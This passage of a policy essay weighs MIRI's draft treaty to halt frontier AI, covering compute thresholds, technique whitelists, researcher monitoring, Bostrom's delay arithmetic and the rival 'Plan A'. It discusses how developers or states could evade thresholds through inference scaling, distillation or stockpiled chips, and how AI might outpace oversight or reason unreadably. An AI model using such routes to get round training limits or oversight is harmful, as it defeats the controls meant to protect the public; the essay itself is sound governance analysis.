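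Legal precedents offer limited reassurance. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone creates it, even in private hands. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates the right to free speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have settled it. The United States also used arms export rules to restrict encryption until 1996, but strong encryption now protects ordinary web browsing. Algorithms are more like encryption than bombs in that someone who knows the method needs little else to use it.

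The draft's AI Technique Whitelist would help catch violations by listing approved techniques, including all the major methods known when the agreement began. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in the code for a training run above 10^22 FLOP, they would have evidence of forbidden research. A secret group therefore could not use monitored chips to test whether a new idea worked at larger scales. The list would not catch small experiments or work on hidden chips, though Scher suggests officials could extend it to smaller runs on monitored hardware.

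MIRI also proposes to watch researchers. The leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and Scher and colleagues think only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. Officials could interview researchers and track where they work. A company such as OpenAI might keep building products from existing models, with the draft's auditors on site. The United States already stations two government inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. In the 1990s, an international centre found peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists so that they would have less reason to sell their skills.

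Scher guesses that if the top 500 researchers stopped frontier work, algorithms would improve at about a third of their current pace. This would help, but probably not enough. If the computation needed for a given capability now falls by 20× a year, a third of that pace on a logarithmic scale is still about 2.7× a year, close to the historical rate that Scher and colleagues give as a reason for the ban. At 2.7× a year, the computation needed would fall 100-fold, from the Strict Threshold to the Monitored Threshold, in about four and a half years, but the halt could last decades. Scher accepts that governments might need to slow research further, which would mean watching many more people. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

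### Getting more from the same model

A developer can also improve a model's results after training by letting it generate more text as it works through a problem. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warned that rapid growth in this use of computation could derail rules based on training thresholds. *The Inference Gap* argues that developers could reach frontier capabilities by training a model below a legal threshold and then using heavy computation afterwards.

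During a fellowship at MIRI, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested whether developers could make up for less training by using more computation at inference. His paper, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compares models' test scores with the amount of text they generated and the computation used to train them. Generating more text improved scores by less and less until they levelled off, and models with more training scored higher at any given amount of text. He estimates that a developer who uses a tenth of the training computation needs about 25 times as much inference computation to get the same result. The token counts in his main example imply a smaller ratio, about 14, but that is still a large increase, and extra inference can make up for only a limited reduction in training.

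This supports using training thresholds, at least for now, though governments would have to set them low enough to account for gains from inference. The data were sparse, and the analysis did not cover methods that generate many answers and keep the best ones.

Ruiloba Portilla is more concerned about developers using a model's long, careful answers to train a better model of similar size, then repeating the process. He could not tell from public data whether companies were doing this successfully, but it was becoming much cheaper, as the cost of running a standard set of tests at a given level of performance was falling by about 73× a year. The draft limits training FLOP, but its definition of a training run does not clearly include the computation another model uses to write the training data. The list of approved techniques could exclude such methods in larger runs, but not in those below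 10^22 FLOP.

### When AI does the research

The plan to watch a few hundred people assumes that people do the important work. In November 2025 Scher wrote that, as far as he knew, AIs were not yet good enough to drive progress in AI research. He warned that verification would be harder if this changed, which he gave as one of the main reasons to reach an agreement soon.

By early 2026, the assumption looked less secure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's early 2026 data, found that this length was growing by about 10× a year, up from about 3× a year before 2024. It predicted slower growth from 2026 or 2027, however.

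This matters to the draft because much of AI research is writing and running code for experiments. If a model could do such work for long stretches without help, a small group could use it in place of some of the skilled people it could not recruit.

People may still be better than models at deciding which research projects are worth starting. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% agreement among the researchers and 50% for random guessing. If people are still better at this, the plan to watch leading researchers would have some value, but less as models took over more of the remaining work.

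Existing models would stay in use, so each year of delay before an agreement would also leave stronger research assistants in circulation. Scher and colleagues recognise that if models could do much of the work of AI development, governments would have to control how people used them as well as how companies trained them. They expect this to be much harder than detecting a new training run. Slow network cables would not help, because they still permit inference. Officials could switch off the chips, but doing so widely would remove the AI services meant to make membership attractive.

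## Are the costs too high, and would a milder plan do better?

MIRI has a reason to set the limits low because it fears hidden chips and better algorithms, but lower limits also rule out more AI that would be useful.

### How low the limits are

The Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP is below the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1 and far below the thresholds in existing law. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26. Developers who exceed those thresholds take on extra safety duties but can continue training, whereas MIRI would ban new models above 10^24. A reader who made this comparison online warned that politicians might dismiss the proposal as extreme, and suspected that lawmakers had chosen their thresholds for political feasibility rather than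 safety. MIRI replied that its own reasoning had concentrated on safety.

Another reader thought the limit of 16 H100s on unmonitored clusters was too strict. The largest training runs at the time used about 5×10^26 FLOP. Sixteen chips, each performing 5×10^14 operations a second, would need about 2,000 years to complete such a run. Since runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe, the reader proposed allowing 64 chips, which would need about 50 years to match them even if algorithms became ten times as efficient.

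MIRI replied that the agreement's limit, the Strict Threshold, is 10^24 FLOP, which is 500 times less than a frontier run, and that the chips work twice as fast at 8-bit precision. On those assumptions, 64 H100s would reach the threshold in six months, while 16 would take two years. The tenfold improvement in algorithms might take only a year or so. The proposal for 64 chips therefore makes sense only if 10^24 is too low.

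MIRI's main argument for the 10^24 FLOP threshold is that nobody knows how much computation would produce ASI. Researchers can predict how a model's error in guessing the next word will fall as training grows, but not which abilities will appear, and even those predictions assume fixed algorithms and data. MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. It also expected any agreement to take one or two years to come into effect, while algorithms kept improving. If the computation needed for a given capability fell by 3× a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years later would match one of 9×10^24 at the start. At 20× a year, it would match one of 4×10^26, close to the largest runs of 2025, and the threshold would look much less extreme.

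MIRI admits it is still gambling that 10^24 FLOP is too little for ASI. One commenter thought 10^20 might be enough. A single H100 could perform that much computation in little more than a day, and no inspector could prevent it. The fog argument supports caution, but it assumes that braking does little harm, and it can't show that 10^24 is a better limit than 10^23 or 10^25.

### What the world would give up

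A halt would stop the development of better general-purpose models. AI companies would lose the products they expected to sell, and investors would lose much of the value of the shares and data centres they had bought because they expected those products. Scientists and doctors would go without any help that stronger models could have given them. Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would cause such losses but give no figure for them, so a government could not use their paper to compare the plan with one that would cause smaller losses.

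To limit the damage, the draft leaves current models in use and lets factories keep making AI chips, although the Executive Council could cap yearly production to prevent stockpiling. The Constitution would also require the US government to compensate owners for any chips it seized. Scher and colleagues hope the research ban would have negligible effects outside AI. That seems optimistic for chip-making, because the draft restricts advances in fabricating AI-relevant chips, and some of the same processes make smartphone chips. Ordinary electronics might improve more slowly too.

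Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and favours a slowdown, argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that world output could double every year even if governments slowed AI down. This is a poor estimate of what the draft would cost, because it assumes the arrival of far more capable AI that people can control. But anyone who accepts his claim must think that a halt lasting decades would be enormously expensive.

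### Does delay cost lives?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a delay would let people die whom superintelligence might have saved. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a well-behaved superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He is criticising Yudkowsky and Soares's book and their treaty, not MIRI's November 2025 draft, and he says his analysis does not by itself imply any policy. He also considers only the interests of people alive now.

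In his simplest calculation, people have 40 years left on average. A successful launch of superintelligence would reduce everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone immediately, it increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so any risk below about 97% would be worth taking. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

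That compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then considers delaying the launch while safety research reduces the risk, though some people die in the meantime. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months when the risk starts at 20%, a little over nine years when it starts at 50%, and nearly fourteen years when it starts at 80%.

Supporters of a halt can reply by comparing expected deaths. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and about 62 million people die each year at Bostrom's daily rate. If a halt removed the whole risk, it would take about 13 years for deaths during the delay to equal the expected deaths it prevented, even if superintelligence would otherwise have ended death at once. It would take about 15 months for a 1% risk and about 64 years for a 50% risk.

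A real halt would reduce the risk gradually, and its value depends on how fast. Bostrom's basic model can also show how high the initial risk must be before a halt of a given length gives people now alive more expected years than an immediate launch:

| Length of halt | If the risk falls 1% a year | If it falls 10% a year | If it falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 71% | 24% | 12% |
| 10 years | 73% | 29% | 22% |
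| 30 years | 79% | 52% | 51% |
| 50 years | 84% | 69% | 69% |

The figures for short halts are too high. The model assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, the constant rate that gives people an average of 40 more years to live. The true rate is now about 0.75%, because most people die old. At that rate, a five-year halt would break even at an initial risk of about 8%, not 24%, if the risk fell by 10% a year. So a 10% risk could justify a halt of several years for the sake of people alive today, but a halt of decades would require a considerably higher risk. Yudkowsky and Soares think the risk is that high, but most AI researchers do not. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

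The results also depend on values that no experiment can settle. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year. In Bostrom's basic model, it is best to launch immediately, but if people discount future years of life by 3% a year, it is best to wait 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, an immediate launch is best again. Bostrom accepts that a foreseeable breakthrough against ageing could make it sensible to wait as long as 50 years, but he does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is without superintelligence. This omission matters to MIRI's case because the draft would allow medical research with specialised AI to continue.

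Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead!* attacks Bostrom's decision to leave out future generations. Haggstrom also says that most people would be appalled by the bargain Bostrom describes, and that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom explicitly left future generations for later work, so the two are partly answering different questions. But a government deciding whether to sign an agreement could not leave out future generations, because extinction would also prevent them from ever living.

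A longer halt isn't necessarily better, even if we count future generations. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligence might protect humanity from other dangers, such as engineered diseases. Delay tends to reduce the total risk of extinction if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks combined. Otherwise, delay tends to increase the total risk.

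### Would a halt slow alignment research?

All these calculations depend on how quickly the risk falls during a halt, and some critics think it would fall slowly under MIRI's plan. An advocate of Plan A argued online that alignment research needs more than time. It also benefits from stronger models, both as assistants and as subjects for experiments, and from plenty of computing power, money and talented people. He agreed that the world might need to halt for decades but did not think this was certain, and he thought a ban on AI research would badly slow safety research. Bostrom similarly assumes that safety improves fastest just after developers have a very capable system to study, so in many of his scenarios it is best to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before wide use.

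Scher and colleagues doubt that AI could do the hardest alignment work in time. The first human-level systems might not solve the problem quickly. Stronger systems would have a better chance, but building them would increase the danger that the research is meant to remove. People would also need to trust these systems, or find a way to get honest work from them without trusting them. Scher and colleagues say that AI companies have published no detailed plan for doing this. They concede that the approach might work if developers were far more careful than they are today, but call it "an irresponsible gamble".

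This is a good reason not to rely on automated research, but it doesn't show that alignment research would go well without stronger models. Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only once models are highly capable. If so, researchers who work on today's models could spend decades solving the wrong problems.

One defender of the draft suggested that exceptions could deal with this. If a government safety team needed more computation for an experiment, it could ask the international body, which could have independent experts check the request and then provide a data centre. The draft's exceptions do cover safety evaluations. However, the United States or China could veto any exception, and training a dangerous model to study it would be hard to describe as safe. Researchers would probably get exceptions for modest experiments but not for the ones Plan A's supporters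 most want.

### Plan A

Plan A would let AI become much more capable, but under joint American and Chinese control. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes the plan in a detailed scenario and recommends it. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the two governments delay it until 2040. Semafor quotes Kokotajlo as saying that his group are "not exactly de-growthers" but that people must avoid the risks if they want the benefits.

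The United States and China would stop improving AI software when AI was about to take over AI research, but would keep adding chips. Developers could then make models more capable by running them on more hardware, while researchers used those models to work on alignment. Companies would have to publish their research. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* explains that regulators in both countries would ban the most dangerous lines of research, and that anyone could inspect the evidence behind a ban. According to *Total research transparency would be nice*, the aim is to learn which methods are frightening and stop using them.

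Enforcement would depend on each side's ability to destroy the other's computing power. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the other to keep running.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that the growing stock of chips would make a collapse of the deal much more dangerous. Total computing power in the scenario grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be 25 times as fast as one without the deal. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast. A process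 that would have taken a year without the deal might take two weeks in 2033 or a day in 2040.

Forethought also doubts that either country would carry out its threat. If the United States cheated and China destroyed American data centres, China could expect to lose its own. By then, much of both economies would depend on data centres, and the American developers might already have copied their models elsewhere. A country that hesitated for a few days could act too late.

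How much this matters depends on the risk without a deal. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion were 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one could hardly be worse. If the risk were 10%, and a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, Plan A could add a lot of danger. Forethought is still sympathetic to the plan but would start by freezing the supply of chips and improving software slowly, because governments could add chips later much more easily than they could destroy them. The disadvantages are that software is easier to steal and that smaller, more efficient models may reason in ways people cannot read.

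MIRI's draft shares some of this weakness because it also lets chips accumulate. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could break out much faster with existing chips than if it had to rebuild the whole industry, which might take a decade or more. But the draft would ban better chips, could cap production, and would forbid the algorithms and large training runs that would bring a cheater close to ASI. A collapse of Plan A would therefore leave the world nearer to superintelligence than a collapse of MIRI's deal. Plan A's supporters accept this because they expect to have learned more about controlling AI by then, and because they doubt that a halt could last 30 years. However, deals of this kind often broke down in their own war games.

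### How would the halt end?

Plan A's supporters also complain that MIRI's draft has no exit plan. It has unlimited duration, and none of its articles says when training can resume. Scher and colleagues do suggest some conditions elsewhere in the paper:

- alignment researchers have solved problems successfully for years
- experts agree on which methods would work for ASI
- governments have strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
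- a cautious, globally monitored project is ready to do the work

World leaders might also want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power first. Scher and colleagues say that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They want an agreement that can last for decades because nobody knows how hard alignment will be. Leaders could still decide later that a shorter halt was enough.

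These are reasonable aims, but nobody could use them as a test. The paper doesn't say how many years of success would be enough or who would judge whether experts agreed, and success with small models might reveal little about larger ones. The Executive Council would hold a review conference every three years, but both the United States and China would have to consent to any change to the limits. If one country thought ASI was safe and the other did not, the halt would continue, and the first would have to accept it or leave. Bostrom warns that a pause meant to be brief could become permanent in this way.

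A defender replied that Plan A has no clearer exit, and that an international body could judge the evidence, once it exists, better than anyone can now. If such a body began to approve more capable models, MIRI's agreement would closely resemble Plan A. Yudkowsky and Soares also want humanity to build superintelligence eventually. According to Bostrom, they suggest that genetically engineered geniuses should guide the transition, and such people would need about two decades to grow up. Plan A's supporters would also fall back on enhancing human intelligence if they could not control their AI systems. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how capable AI should become before a long wait.

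### Surveillance and the concentration of power

The draft's monitoring of chips and researchers would give governments powers that an authoritarian leader could abuse. Scher and colleagues say penalties for forbidden research might need to be severe, and raise the idea of treating a deliberate attempt to build ASI as a crime against humanity. Bostrom lists a shift towards totalitarianism among the possible side effects of enforcing a pause.

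Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse the system but think the present course is much worse. They argue that a private company will probably build ASI with little public oversight. If its developers managed to align it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, and they might be impossible to remove. They add that the United States already carries out extensive surveillance and regulates nuclear plants and research. Narrow legal powers, international checks and transparency could reduce the danger of abuse.

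The argument about private control is strongest for people who reject MIRI's view of alignment. If nobody can control ASI, as MIRI believes, its builders will die with everyone else rather than become dictators. If somebody can control it, a tiny group could take power, but a halt would also delay real benefits. Someone who thinks ASI may or may not be controllable could still accept the whole reply.

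The comparison also leaves out what governments could do with the AI they already have. The draft would let them keep using existing models for surveillance and propaganda, and it would give inspectors less physical access to sensitive military and intelligence data centres. It protects whistleblowers, but the Technical Body would have no general duty to publish its evidence. Plan A's rule that anyone can inspect the reasons for a research ban would be a useful addition, provided officials could publish those reasons without teaching people the forbidden methods.

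Forethought fears that Plan A would help China catch up in both chips and algorithms, and that if the deal then failed, China might win the race and a single dictator might rule the world. MIRI's draft would make that outcome less likely by keeping both countries further from ASI, but to do this it would give the Chinese and American governments joint authority over everyone else's AI.
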